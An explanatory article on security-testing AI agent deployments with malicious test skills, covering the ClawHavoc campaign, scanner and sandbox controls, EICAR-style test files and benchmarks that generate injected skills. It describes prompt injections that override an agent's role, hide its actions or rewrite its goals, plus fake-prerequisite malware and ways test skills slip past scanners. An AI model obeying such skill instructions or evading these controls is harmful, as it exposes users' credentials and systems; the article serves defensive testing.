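# Testing agent deployments with deliberately malicious test skills

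## Agent skills, the attacks they can carry and the controls under test

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by reading files, running commands and calling online services. An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads to do one kind of task, such as filling in PDF forms. Users install skills from public or private catalogues called registries, such as ClawHub and skills.sh, where attackers have published malicious skills. An organisation that runs agents can check its defences by building and installing test skills that look or act malicious in a controlled way, then recording what its controls block, what they detect and what gets through.

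Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced the skill format in October 2025 in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). The format became an open standard that December. By mid-2026, the SkillsMP marketplace had over 1.6 million skills and ClawHub had over 64,000, according to *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of malicious skills.

### How an agent uses a skill

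Every skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md. The file opens with a short block of metadata, with at least a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary text. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. The standard's introduction, Agent Skills' *What are skills*, places no particular restriction on the structure or content of the instructions.

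The agent loads a skill in stages, mainly to save space in its context (the text the model can see at a given moment). At start-up it reads only the name and description of each installed skill. According to Google Cloud's *Agent skills*, the description can be at most 1,024 characters long. When a user's request matches a description, the agent loads that skill's full instructions and follows them, opening other files and running scripts as instructed.

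So a malicious skill can sit on a machine for weeks and do nothing until somebody asks for the thing its description offers. A tester who installs a test skill and never sends a matching request has mostly tested the installation. (Mostly, because some attacks fire earlier. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a catalogue of risks from the software-security foundation of that name, describes skill loaders that run code hidden in the metadata or in a dependency as soon as they load the skill.)

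Anthropic's example skill includes a Python script that extracts the form fields from a PDF. Claude can run the script without loading it into context, which is efficient but means that a model may run code it has never read.

### Software and instruction in one folder

Programmers have long had to worry about dependencies, the third-party packages that their software pulls in from registries such as npm or PyPI. A skill is a dependency too, because somebody else wrote it and its code runs on the user's machine. Unlike a conventional package, it also contains instructions to the model, which allow different attacks than the code does.

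Code injection places harmful code in a skill's scripts or code blocks. Guo and colleagues show a skill named math-calculator whose script opens a remote shell to an attacker. Its code is functionally identical to that of a known malicious PyPI package except for the target address. Prompt injection places harmful instructions to the agent in the skill's written text, and the scripts can all be harmless. In a mixed attack, the text contains instructions for the agent to prepare something, such as a configuration file, which a script then uses to do the damage. Neither part need look fully malicious on its own, so if one reviewer checks the scripts and another checks the text, both could approve the skill.

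Whether an attack is in a skill's instructions or its scripts, it usually acts with the agent's own privileges. The instructions enter the same context as the user's request, and the model carries them out with the tools it already has. Any script starts as a process of the agent, not as a separate program under its own account. A skill can therefore read the user's email if the agent can. Unit 42, the threat-research team of Palo Alto Networks, points out that a malicious skill can act through the agent's logged-in sessions and needs no conventional exploit.

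Settings that appear to narrow this access may not do so. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people host on their own machines, lets an operator list which skills each agent may see. OpenClaw's *Skills* documentation warns that this list does not restrict the command shell, which the operator has to restrict separately. OpenClaw also places the API keys configured for a skill in the host process's environment for the length of the agent's turn, and a script that the agent starts on the host would ordinarily inherit them.

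### ClawHavoc

ClawHub is OpenClaw's public registry. In January 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish there, The Hacker News reported. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the response team of the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to January 27. The mass release began on January 31, when seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account. A day later, the security company Koi disclosed the malicious skills in its own *ClawHavoc* (2026), an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi judged 341 of them malicious and attributed 335 to what appeared to be one campaign.

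Very little about these skills looked wrong to the people installing them, and the setup steps would have seemed normal to anyone who had set up AI tools before. A user searching ClawHub for a tool to track a cryptocurrency wallet or summarise YouTube videos would find one with professional-looking documentation. Antiy CERT found files of 500 to 700 lines that covered features, interfaces and use cases. The "Prerequisites" section listed a helper program that the skill supposedly needed. Windows users got a link to a password-protected archive, along with the password, and macOS users got a command to paste into the Terminal.

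The helper program was the malware. On Windows it was a trojan that records keystrokes. On macOS it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Atomic Stealer showed a dialog asking for the system password, then collected saved browser passwords, keychain entries, SSH keys, Telegram sessions, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

Accounts differ on whom the prerequisite was meant to fool. Antiy CERT describes a trick on the human reader, who downloads the file and pastes the command. Guo and colleagues describe the agent as the victim, since it treats the prerequisite as legitimate guidance and complies. Both can be right, because people and agents both read SKILL.md, but the two cases call for different controls. A test modelled on ClawHavoc should record whether the person or the agent fetched the file.

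Six of Koi's 341 skills used other methods of attack. Two could search a betting market as advertised but contained a remote-shell command hidden around line 180 of the code, so the attack ran during normal use. Another posed as a weather tool, read the agent's file of API keys and sent the contents to a public web service.

Counts of the campaign's size vary. Antiy CERT had counted 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts by February 5, while Koi had counted 824 skills by February 16. Antiy CERT included packages that had already been removed from ClawHub, which probably explains part of the gap. The method was still in use after the takedown. On May 17, Unit 42 saw an account publish two skills with the same fake prerequisite and a new server behind it.

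### One skill, from registry to removal

Suppose a security team builds a test skill described as an invoice sorter. Its instructions tell the agent to run a bundled script, which reads a file containing a canary and tries to send its contents to a server the team owns. A canary is a fake credential or unique marker that proves data leaked if it appears anywhere other than where it was placed. The skill goes through seven kinds of control between the registry and the final clean-up.

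An **admission check** is any control that acts before installation: a scanner, an allowlist, a signature check or human review. After ClawHavoc, OpenClaw arranged for VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, to examine every skill published on ClawHub. Benign skills are approved automatically, suspicious ones stay available with a warning label, and malicious ones can't be downloaded. Skills are re-scanned daily in case they turn malicious later. OpenClaw acknowledged in its announcement that a harmful instruction in plain language will not trigger a virus signature. Operators can also set an install policy, a local command that inspects each skill before it is installed. The policy fails closed, so a skill is not installed if the command gives no valid answer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model* also describes a built-in scanner that checks a skill's code line by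 line for dangerous patterns before the agent loads it.

How a test skill reaches OpenClaw affects which controls the test covers. The registry's scanner doesn't check skills that come from a local folder. OpenClaw picks up any SKILL.md under its skill directories, so a folder that someone copies there by hand also bypasses the install policy.

**The model's own refusal** becomes possible once a request matches the skill's description, because the model then reads the instructions and can decline if it recognises an attack. It can recognise an attack only in what it reads. The invoice skill's instructions just tell the model to run a script, as many legitimate skills do, so the model sees nothing to refuse unless it opens the script. It would be much more likely to catch the same theft in the written instructions. Building both versions of the skill would therefore help a team measure how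 well refusal protects its deployment.

Many agents can show a **permission prompt** and wait for a person to approve a command. OWASP calls for explicit user review before anything in a "Prerequisites" section runs. However, a prompt typically shows the command and not its effects, so a request to run the invoice script looks like what the user just asked for. ClawHavoc's victims did more than click "approve". They opened a terminal and pasted the command themselves, which is some reason to doubt that a prompt alone would offer much protection.

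A **sandbox** confines the script to a container or a restricted process with its own view of the files. In OpenClaw it is a separate control that the operator has to configure, and OWASP believes that most users never do. It can make a large difference, because the API keys that OpenClaw passes to the host process do not enter the sandbox, so a script inside cannot get them that way. But confinement also makes the agent less useful. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* called tight confinement the only real countermeasure and noted that it is the opposite of what OpenClaw is for. A malicious script can use anything the sandbox exposes for legitimate work, such as the invoices that an invoice-sorting agent needs.

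**Limits on outgoing traffic** apply when the script has the canary and tries to send it. OWASP recommends a list of permitted domains for each skill rather than a single switch that turns the network on or off. Such a list does not block data sent to a domain that is on it. Unit 42 describes a group of skills that sent stolen cryptocurrency keys through Telegram's bot API, and a company whose agents post to Telegram will have allowed that domain.

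**Monitoring** covers the logs of what the agent and its scripts did, and the alerts based on them. Unit 42 suggests comparing a skill's outgoing connections with its documentation and treating any undocumented address as a warning sign. This rule is easy to apply, and it would clearly flag a skill that sorts local invoices but contacts an unknown server. It would not have helped in an attack where the user follows a documented "prerequisite".

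The last control is **removing the skill and revoking credentials**. Deleting the skill's folder may not be enough. Some ClawHub skills registered scheduled jobs, which keep running after the skill is gone, and OWASP describes skills that write instructions into the agent's identity or memory files, where they survive an uninstall. Stolen keys also still work for the attacker. Antiy CERT therefore told OpenClaw users to remove the skills and change every password and token connected with the agent.

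The table gives, for each control, what the invoice skill can reveal and where the testers would look for the answer.

| Control | What the test can settle | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Admission check | Blocked: did the installation stop, or go ahead with a warning? | Scan verdict, installer log |
| Model's own refusal | Blocked and noticed: did the model decline, and did it tell the user why? | Agent transcript |
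| Permission prompt | Blocked: did a prompt appear before the harmful step, and did the person say no? | Approval log, interview |
| Sandbox | Contained: could the script open the canary file? | Trace of file accesses |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | Contained: did the canary reach the team's server? | Server and firewall logs |
| Monitoring | Noticed: did an alert reach a person, how soon, and did it identify the skill? | Alert queue |
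| Removal and revocation | Contained: does anything left behind still run, and has somebody replaced every exposed credential? | Scheduled jobs, memory files, key records |

If the scanner rejects the invoice skill, the team learns that the scanner works on this skill but learns nothing about the sandbox or the firewall, because the skill never reaches them. To test the later controls, somebody has to deliberately let the skill past the earlier ones. The team has to disclose this in the write-up, or readers will see that the skill reached the firewall and conclude that the scanner missed it.

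### Scanner trials, sandbox runs and deployment exercises

People report results from three quite different procedures in nearly the same words ("the tool detected 90% of attacks"), which causes a lot of confusion.

In a scanner trial, the tester gives a scanner a set of malicious and benign skill folders and records its verdicts without running any of the skills. Such a trial takes few resources and is repeatable, so it can be large. Guo and colleagues tested nine skill scanners, some in more than one mode, on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. The results show how the scanners classified those files. They don't show whether an agent would have carried out the attacks that the scanners missed.

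A sandbox run tests a skill with a real agent. In the same project, Guo and colleagues put each generated skill in an isolated container where OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, would find it. They sent a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose, allowed up to 360 seconds, and recorded the agent's text output and every network connection, file access and new process. For code injection and mixed attacks, they searched this record for the specific addresses, paths or commands that the attack should produce, and used a second language model to interpret cases that simple matching missed. Prompt injection often leaves no such trace, so for those attacks the second model classified the agent's output as triggered (the agent's behaviour changed as the attacker intended), detected (the agent spotted the injection and refused) or ineffective (the agent behaved normally).

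Guo and colleagues ran the agent to verify the samples, not to grade the agent. For prompt injection, they therefore count both "triggered" and "detected" as a pass, since either result shows that the skill carries a real attack. Reading the pass rate as the attack success rate would count the agent's refusals as successful attacks. An experimenter measuring an agent's resistance should count the two results separately.

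A deployment exercise is an authorised test in which a team installs test skills in a working agent deployment or a faithful copy of it. It is the only kind of test that involves the company's real network rules, approval habits, alerts and the people who answer them, so only it can provide evidence about the last rows of the table. A team might manage a dozen skills in a week, which can expose a missing firewall rule but is too few to support a claim about what percentage of attacks the company would stop. The findings also apply to only one configuration and may no longer hold after the next change of model or settings.

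### Recall, false positives, precision and canaries

In a hypothetical trial, a scanner checks 20 malicious test skills and 500 benign ones. It flags 16 of the malicious skills and 25 of the benign ones.

- **Recall** is the share of malicious skills that a control flags: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of benign skills that a control flags: 25 of 500, or 5%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged skills that are in fact malicious: 16 of 41, or 39%.

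Recall and the false-positive rate carry over to other collections with similar kinds of skills, but precision doesn't, because it depends on how common malicious skills are. If the same scanner checks 10,000 skills, of which 10 are malicious, it will flag about 8 of those 10 along with some 500 harmless skills, so its precision will be less than 2%. A reviewer will have to open about 60 harmless skills for each malicious one, and may well soon stop reading carefully.

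All of this assumes that the tester knows which skills are benign, which is hard to establish. Guo and colleagues used the 4,000 most downloaded skills on ClawHub as their benign set because these had passed the registry's screening and a mistake about them would affect the most users. That choice is reasonable, but popularity is weak evidence that a skill is benign. OWASP states that at the height of the infection, five of ClawHub's seven most downloaded skills were malware. Any malicious skill left in the benign set makes a good scanner look worse, because correctly flagging it counts as a false alarm.

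Suppose the team now installs the four test skills that the scanner missed, each on a separate agent with a unique fake API key as its canary. Two of the keys turn up on the team's server, so those two skills certainly caused a leak, and the keys identify the agents involved. For the other two skills, the model may have refused, the firewall may have dropped the connection, the script may have crashed, or the request may never have matched the skill's description. The team can tell these apart only by checking the transcript and the traces. A key may also have leaked without being detected. Atomic Stealer compresses stolen data into an archive before sending it, so a monitoring rule that searches outgoing traffic for the literal text of a canary would miss a key sent that way.

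## Harmless test files that check whether a scanner is working

A scanner raises no alarms if it has stopped running or if there is nothing bad to find, so a team needs a safe way to set off the alarm on purpose before measuring recall. Antivirus makers solved this problem for ordinary files in the early 1990s by agreeing to flag one particular harmless file.

### The EICAR test file

The EICAR test file is a string of 68 printable characters that is also a valid DOS program, which only displays a line of text containing its own name. Members of CARO, an informal group of antivirus researchers, created it for EICAR, the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research. According to *Test Files and Product Evaluation* (Harley, Myers and Willems, 2010), they designed it so that a helpdesk worker could read the string over the telephone, and the caller could type it into a text editor and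 see whether the antivirus reacted.

Before there was a shared test file, most vendors supplied their own, which other vendors' products did not detect. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* (2006) describes people who need a shared file to check that they deployed their antivirus correctly, rehearse a virus incident or show colleagues what an alert looks like. EICAR compares using a real virus for these purposes to setting fire to the office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works.

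If the administrator receives an alert about the EICAR test file, the scanner is running, it opened the file, and its notifications are getting through. EICAR also offers the file in a zip archive and in a zip within a zip, so a tester can find out how many layers the scanner unpacks.

Detecting the EICAR test file isn't evidence that a scanner would catch real malware, because products detect the file by matching an exact string that their makers agreed on. *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), points out that this agreement is voluntary, so failing to flag the file doesn't prove that a product is bad. AMTSO thinks "EICAR installation check file" would be a better name.

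The original definition had a weakness that a similar test for skills could share. Scanners were supposed to flag any file that began with the 68 characters. Somebody then wrote a worm that began with them, and many scanners reported it as the harmless test file. Since 2003, the definition has allowed only whitespace after the string and limited the whole file to 128 characters.

Products that query a cloud service for a verdict need a different test. For these, AMTSO describes CloudCar, a harmless file that only the vendor's cloud service detects, so the product should flag it when connected to the network and ignore it when disconnected. Every vendor has its own CloudCar, and AV-Comparatives' *Product-specific AV test files and URLs to verify product functionality* lists many other tests that work with only one company's products. A researcher writing for the security company Webroot recalls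 asking colleagues in 1999 for shared test files for scripts and macros, which still don't exist. AMTSO considers a second shared file unlikely, partly because people have misused the first one to compare products.

### Cisco's eicar-test skill

The test samples for Cisco's open-source skill scanner include eicar-test, a skill that contains a few sentences explaining what the EICAR file is, along with the file itself in an assets folder. Its stated purpose is to test the scanner's connection to VirusTotal (skills.sh's *eicar-test*, 2026), which is close to what CloudCar does. If Cisco's scanner reports nothing for this skill, the tester should check for a missing API key or a blocked connection before trusting the scanner's other verdicts on binary files.

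The eicar-test skill could also test what happens after a detection. PyPI's *Security scanner for Agent Skills packages* shows that Cisco's scanner can fail an automated build when it finds a sufficiently severe threat. A team that relies on this feature can submit the skill and see whether the build fails.

Other services have judged the skill harmless. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *eicar-test*, an audit displayed on skills.sh, rated it safe in February 2026. Tessl's *eicar-test*, a page on a site that lists and reviews skills, shows that it passed a check by the security company Snyk with no known issues.

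"Safe" is the right answer for somebody deciding whether to install the skill, because the EICAR file can't harm the agent or the machine. AMTSO reports that most security researchers think it's inappropriate to flag a harmless file as malicious. Neither service had promised to follow the EICAR convention for skills.

A plain "safe" is nearly useless to somebody testing the service, though, because a service that never opened the file would give the same answer. The services may not have opened the file here. Gen Agent Trust Hub refers to the EICAR file "mentioned" in the skill and states that the skill contained no scripts or code files. The quality review on Tessl also found that the skill referred to an assets folder but had no bundled files for it. If the services received only SKILL.md, they judged a description of a test file, and would presumably have given the same verdict if the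 assets folder had contained real malware.

Antivirus products typically handle this better, by reporting the file under an obvious name such as "EICAR-AV-Test". The administrator learns that detection works and also that there is nothing to clean up. Skill scanners could have a separate "test file detected" verdict for the same purpose. (Tessl's automated evaluation of the skill comes close: Tessl lists "EICAR is safe" and "Expects malicious detection" as criteria side by side.)

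A team can check whether a service reads a skill's assets by placing the EICAR file in an otherwise ordinary skill whose text never mentions it. A scanner that inspects binaries should still report the file. But a scanner that passes this check could miss skills like those in ClawHavoc, which linked to malware on outside servers and had no binary in the skill folder to inspect.

Socket's *prompt-injection-test* (2026), another audit on skills.sh, judged Cisco's prompt-injection-test skill much more harshly, failing it as high-severity malware while also calling it "malicious/test content". The skill contains a command to download and run a script from an example.com address. That domain is reserved for documentation, so the command shouldn't reach a real attacker. Socket still has a point, because apart from the address, this is what a real attack looks like, and an agent might well try to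 run it.

### No agreed test string for malicious instructions

Prompt injection appears to have no equivalent of the EICAR file, and individual tools have their own conventions. *prompt_injection* describes a benchmark from the AI company DataRobot in which each test pairs an attack with a marker that the agent must not output. The agent scores 1 if the marker is absent and 0 if it appears. The marker standardises how to recognise a successful attack but not the attack's wording, and the benchmark tests the agent instead of the scanner.

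Spam filters have a test string, a meaningless run of characters that SpamAssassin gives a very high spam score. The makers of skill scanners could agree on a similar string to show that a scanner is running and reading SKILL.md. It wouldn't test how well the scanner judges instructions, which is what most needs testing.

Using a realistic instruction instead is a problem because its meaning changes with the skill around it. Guo and colleagues argue that whether a skill is malicious usually depends on whether its advertised task justifies the actions and authority it requests. "Upload the user's documents to this server" is normal in a backup skill and alarming in a spelling checker. A scanner that flagged the sentence everywhere would pass the test but would also raise false alarms on legitimate backup skills.

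Labeling a test skill as harmless can also cause problems when a language model does the scanning. Antivirus software matches the bytes of the EICAR file, so the word "TEST" in the string doesn't weaken the match. A model interprets the words, so it may reasonably call a skill safe if the text says it is a harmless test. If the text omits that label and gives a real instruction, an agent that loads the skill may carry it out. AMTSO raised a similar question about simulated malware, asking whether a security product should detect an object as malicious if it isn't intended to do harm.

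Repeated runs of the same test can also give different results. The security vendor ARMO cites guidance from MITRE, a US research organisation that catalogues software weaknesses, to run each prompt-injection test several times and repeat it whenever the model or its weights change. A single alert from a model-based scanner is therefore weaker evidence that the scanner will raise the same alert again than a match on the EICAR string would be.

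Finally, attackers could copy an agreed sentence into their own skills, as the worm's author did with the EICAR string. If scanners labelled every skill containing the sentence as a test, they could mislabel real attacks too. EICAR fixed this by allowing almost nothing else in the file, but a valid SKILL.md needs at least a name and a description. Vendors could instead agree on one complete skill folder that must match byte for byte. As with the EICAR file, detecting it would prove little about whether a scanner can catch real attacks.

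### Test skills in public directories

Cisco's test skills have spread beyond its own repository. skills.sh first recorded eicar-test on February 3, 2026, and showed 62 installs of it in June. A month earlier, the skills.sh page *cisco-ai-defense/skill-scanner* listed 14 skills from the repository with 650 installs in total, including 52 of prompt-injection-test and 41 of data-exfiltrator.

The install counts for the 14 skills ranged only from 40 to 67, which suggests that many people or automated programs installed the whole collection at once. Some of the people were probably researchers who knew what they were installing. The counts show that test material in a public repository can reach other people's machines, but not whether any agent loaded the skills.

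A test skill can lose the signs that it is test material when it is copied or listed elsewhere. Cisco keeps eicar-test in a folder called "malicious". Open Skill Index's *Skill-scanner eicar-test* gives a command that copies the skill from that folder into Claude Code's skills folder. Open Skill Index's *Skillshub eicar-test* lists a copy from a third party's collection, and that copy's path no longer includes the word "malicious". The skills.sh page for eicar-test shows the repository's 2,100 GitHub stars, although people presumably gave those stars to the scanner.

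Some descriptions present attack samples as defensive tools. Vibe Index's *cisco-ai-defense/skill-scanner* describes data-exfiltrator as a tool that detects leaks of sensitive data and jailbreak-override as one that neutralises jailbreak attempts, so a user looking for protection could install an attack sample. Tessl gave eicar-test a quality score of 14% and recommended adding a "Use when..." clause so that agents could find it more easily. That advice is sensible for ordinary skills, but a harmful test skill should be hard to trigger by accident.

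The label therefore needs to be in the skill's name, its description and the opening lines of SKILL.md, since people are likely to copy those parts. nklisch's *malicious-skill*, a test sample from another scanner project, also ended up in a public directory with an install command. Its description labels it a test fixture and its text explains that none of the suspicious patterns work, so anyone who copies the file also copies the warning.

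A warning like this may give the game away to a model-based scanner. A team that wants a blind test should keep an unlabelled version in a private repository, with a separate record of what it is. It can also store the instructions under a filename other than SKILL.md, so that agents and directories don't recognise the folder as a skill. Cisco's scanner has an option to read a different filename, according to PyPI, so the team can still scan the stored sample. (Installing it in a working deployment calls for stricter containment.)

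### The samples that come with a scanner

Many scanners come with a small set of test skills. Guo and colleagues collected 27 malicious samples from the official test suites of existing tools, and they treat these samples as a record of the attacks that developers considered representative. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a study of scanning by fixed rules and statistics, reports that skill-security-analyzer detects all 11 of its test samples. Chen, Ji and colleagues did not compare their own scanner with this tool because only those 11 samples had been published.

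Such samples help catch regressions, meaning changes that break something that used to work. Suppose a developer relaxes a rule because it flags too many harmless installation scripts. Rerunning the 11 samples takes little effort, and if one now gets through, the developer knows that the change reopened an old gap. A drop in the score is more informative than a score of 100%, which is expected because developers normally fix a failing test before they release the tool.

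A score of 11 out of 11 is a weak estimate of recall. Even if the samples were drawn at random from all malicious skills, a scanner with a true recall of only 76% would still catch all 11 about one time in 20. But the samples weren't random. The same developers usually choose the samples and write the rules, so an attack they never thought of will be missing from both. Guo and colleagues measured recall anywhere from 8.7% to 98.4% for skill scanners on their full benchmark.

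A scanner that flags everything gets a perfect score on a test set that contains only malicious samples. Cisco avoids this problem by including deliberately safe skills, such as one that checks a filename's extension without opening the file. If an update makes the scanner flag that skill, the developers will see the new false alarm.

Tessl's skill scanner lists 20 of Cisco's test skills, 17 of them with a security verdict. Nine received a critical or high warning and eight passed. The passes included eicar-test and skills that Cisco classifies as data exfiltration, backdoors and hidden text. Some of these may be real misses, but others are debatable. The "backdoor" sample, for example, is openly described as compiling source code that the caller provides, which is risky but hardly deceptive. The two companies may simply set different thresholds for flagging a skill, and a scanner's score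 on its maker's own samples depends on the maker's threshold.

Larger collections have a similar bias. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark that merges 13 public sources into 9,740 distinct skills, found that each source has its own mix of attacks. A team would therefore get a broader test by borrowing samples from several scanners than by using one vendor's set, but it would still have to check which attacks are missing from all of them.

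Public samples also become less informative with age. Spycar was a set of harmless programs that imitated spyware's behaviour to test whether security products noticed it. According to AMTSO, vendors then wrote signatures for the Spycar programs themselves, so a detection no longer showed that behavioural monitoring worked. Scanner makers could do the same with any published test skill. Similarly, ARMO thinks public collections of prompt-injection attacks mostly test what classifiers can already catch. Adding more of them increases the number of tests without improving coverage. A team can keep using public samples to catch regressions, but it should write new, private ones for anything it wants to measure.

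## What a test suite should cover

For a team that writes its own test skills, the obvious starting point is the malicious skills that attackers have already published, since these are clearly realistic.

### What attackers have published

For *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two community registries, skills.rest and SkillsMP. They searched the text and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns and found at least one in 4,287 skills. They ran each of these in an isolated container that held fake credentials, and in 762 cases they saw a warning sign, such as a connection to an undocumented domain. Two researchers reviewed all of those cases and confirmed 157 skills as malicious.

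Liu and colleagues confirmed that about one skill in 630 was malicious. This is a minimum, because they never ran the 94,093 skills that matched none of their detection patterns. They based those patterns largely on documented attacks, so the skills they didn't run could easily include a new kind of attack. A single actor, who used a template to impersonate well-known brands, made 54.1% of the confirmed malicious skills.

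Guo and colleagues assembled a larger set for MalSkillBench, with 703 wild samples (malicious skills that real attackers published), all from ClawHub. Of these, 607 (86.3%) use a fake prerequisite, as ClawHavoc did, and 569 (81%) come from just two accounts. Malware delivery is the main behaviour in 609 of the 703, followed by credential theft in 33.

Some of this concentration probably comes from how Guo and colleagues collected the samples. They started with skills named in public reports, looked for other skills by the same accounts, and recovered deleted ones from version histories. This method works very well for large, known campaigns but would tend to miss a lone skill that nobody had reported.

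Only 12 of the 703 skills target the agent's own goals, identity or instructions. One of them, autonomous-mobile-builder, opens with a policy that restricts the agent to a fixed reply and forbids it from explaining what it is doing. Another type includes a script that rewrites the agent's statement of purpose so that the agent serves the attacker's project and spreads it to other agents. Ordinary malicious packages have no equivalent because they have no agent to redirect.

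Guo and colleagues describe prompt injection as nearly absent from their wild samples, but Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at Snyk found it to be common in theirs. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, they confirmed 76 malicious skills in a copy of ClawHub from February 2026. All 76 set off Snyk's detector for malicious code, and 91% also set off its detector for prompt injection.

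The disagreement seems to be mostly about definitions. Snyk counts any hidden or deceptive instruction outside the skill's stated purpose as prompt injection, which would cover many fake prerequisites. Guo and colleagues give a fake prerequisite as an example of prompt injection, yet they appear to count most such skills as code injection. A team that borrows samples should therefore check whether each attack is in the text or the scripts rather than rely on the published label.

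Estimates of how common malicious skills are vary by a factor of about 100. Liu and colleagues put the share at 0.16%. The security company ESET judged more than 3,000 of roughly 900,000 skills, or about 0.3%, to be directly malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). Koi's audit of ClawHub works out to 12%. Unit 42 cites an estimate by Bitdefender, another security company, of about 17% for skills from OpenClaw's first few weeks. These could all be right, because the investigators looked at different registries at different times and defined "malicious" differently.

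A few of the skills in such counts may be somebody's tests. ESET found a group of "debugging helper" skills that tried to open remote shells only within the local network, which fits lab testing better than a real attack. But the same skills also led to the theft of SSH keys and the installation of a cryptocurrency miner, so whether they were tests is debatable. With figures this uncertain, a team can't sensibly match the mix of attacks in its suite to the mix in the real world.

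Attackers also reach agents outside the skill registries. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) describes a campaign of about 7,600 malicious repositories. More than 800 of them posed as skills or as servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. Researchers at the security company Island asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free Walmart MCP server, and both recommended the same malicious repository as their top choice. If a tester always installs the test skills by hand, the suite doesn't cover how agents choose skills. A team that lets its agents find their own skills should also put a test skill in a private registry and see whether an agent picks it.

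### Clean copies that turned malicious

*Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, a report by the agent security company Zenity, describes a campaign on skills.sh in July 2026. On July 2, an attacker copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organisation with a similar name. By July 5, skills.sh listed the copied skills. They were still identical to the originals, so a scanner that passed them that day was correct.

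On July 11, the attacker added a setup guide with instructions for agents to download and run a program. The program collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks, and an agent would open the setup guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Some skills didn't contain the guide's command but pointed to another skill, which pointed to the guide.

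The skills stayed up until August 2, when Zenity reported them and the platforms removed them within 12 hours. The same attacker also published two malicious PyPI packages in July. Defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour.

By then skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the family of skills. That total combines the install counts of several related skills and is not a count of users. Zenity does not know how many victims there were. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity also found hundreds of reserved but empty names, apparently for later attacks.

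If a team draws 20 test skills at random from the 703 wild samples, on average 17 will deliver malware, mostly through a fake prerequisite. There is about a 70% chance that none will target the agent's goals, identity or instructions. Stopping all 20 would be good evidence that the team can stop another ClawHavoc, but little evidence that it can stop mixed attacks or theft through plain written instructions. The suite would also not test for skills that change after approval, because each stored sample is a single version of a skill.

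### A matrix of 108 attacks

Guo and colleagues tried to fill these gaps by listing the attacks they wanted to cover and then building samples of each. They classify an attack by its vector (code injection, prompt injection or mixed), its behaviour and its placement in the skill.

Guo and colleagues list 15 behaviours. Nine act on the machine: data exfiltration, credential theft, running remote code, malware delivery, persistence, remote shells, ransomware, resource abuse such as cryptocurrency mining, and privilege escalation. The other six act on the agent. They replace its role, bypass its safety rules, override its instructions, reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions from its developer), redirect its goal, or insert false or biased content into its answers. Guo and colleagues allow these six only as prompt injection.

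The number of placements depends on the vector, which gives 9×4 + 15×3 + 9×3 = 108 combinations, or cells.

| Vector | Behaviours | Placements | Cells | Samples attempted | Samples admitted | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 9 | 4: a new script, a function added to a script, code inside an existing function, a code block in SKILL.md | 36 | 1,425 | 1,346 | 94.5% |
| Prompt injection | 15 | 3: a skill whose whole purpose is a cover, one to three added sentences, hidden text | 45 | 1,714 | 1,300 | 75.8% |
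| Mixed attack | 9 | 3: the text prepares a downloaded file, a configuration file or content held in memory, and a script uses it | 27 | 618 | 568 | 91.9% |

The matrix works well as a checklist because a team can mark the cells it has tested and see what remains, but it is incomplete. It has no cell for skills that act on the agent through code, such as the skill found in the wild whose script rewrites the agent's purpose. It also doesn't distinguish skills by when they attack, so one that attacks immediately and one that waits for an update fall in the same cell.

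### How a sample gets into the benchmark

To build a sample, the pipeline retrieves two real examples of the chosen behaviour from either a store of 3,026 malicious PyPI packages or a store of 20,961 prompt-injection texts. It also picks a benign skill from SkillsMP as a disguise. A language model modified not to refuse such requests then writes the attack into the benign skill. The model also lists the evidence to expect if the attack works, such as a network address, a file path or a phrase in the agent's reply.

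The pipeline then runs the skill with OpenCode in the sandbox and compares the record with that list. It admits the sample if there is at least one match, or if a second language model judges, with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, that one of the expected behaviours occurred. Otherwise, the first model receives an explanation and rewrites the skill, up to three times. The yields in the table therefore seem to reflect results after any rewrites, not how often the first attempt worked.

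Guo and colleagues call the result "runtime-verified". The label is mostly fair for code injection and mixed attacks. The typical code-injection sample has seven matching pieces of evidence in its record, and the typical mixed attack has six. Errors are still possible because the same model writes the attack and specifies what counts as evidence for it. A script that contacts the expected server but crashes before sending anything could pass.

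The label means much less for prompt injection, because samples the agent refused also passed. Even a standard refusal phrase in the agent's output can count as a match. Guo and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,300 admitted samples the agent obeyed, so an unknown share never made it do anything harmful.

Malicious skills that an agent refuses are still useful for testing a scanner, which should flag them whether or not a particular agent would follow them. They are much less useful for testing a sandbox or a firewall, because an agent that refuses gives those controls nothing to stop. A team that borrows prompt injections to test those controls should first run them on its own agent and keep the ones that work.

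The filter also removes some attacks that a team might want. Guo and colleagues kept 89.7% of the prompt injections in which the whole skill is a cover, but only 62.5% of those in hidden text. Most of the rejected samples presumably had no visible effect on OpenCode, but they could still be harmful if another agent or a later model acted on the hidden text.

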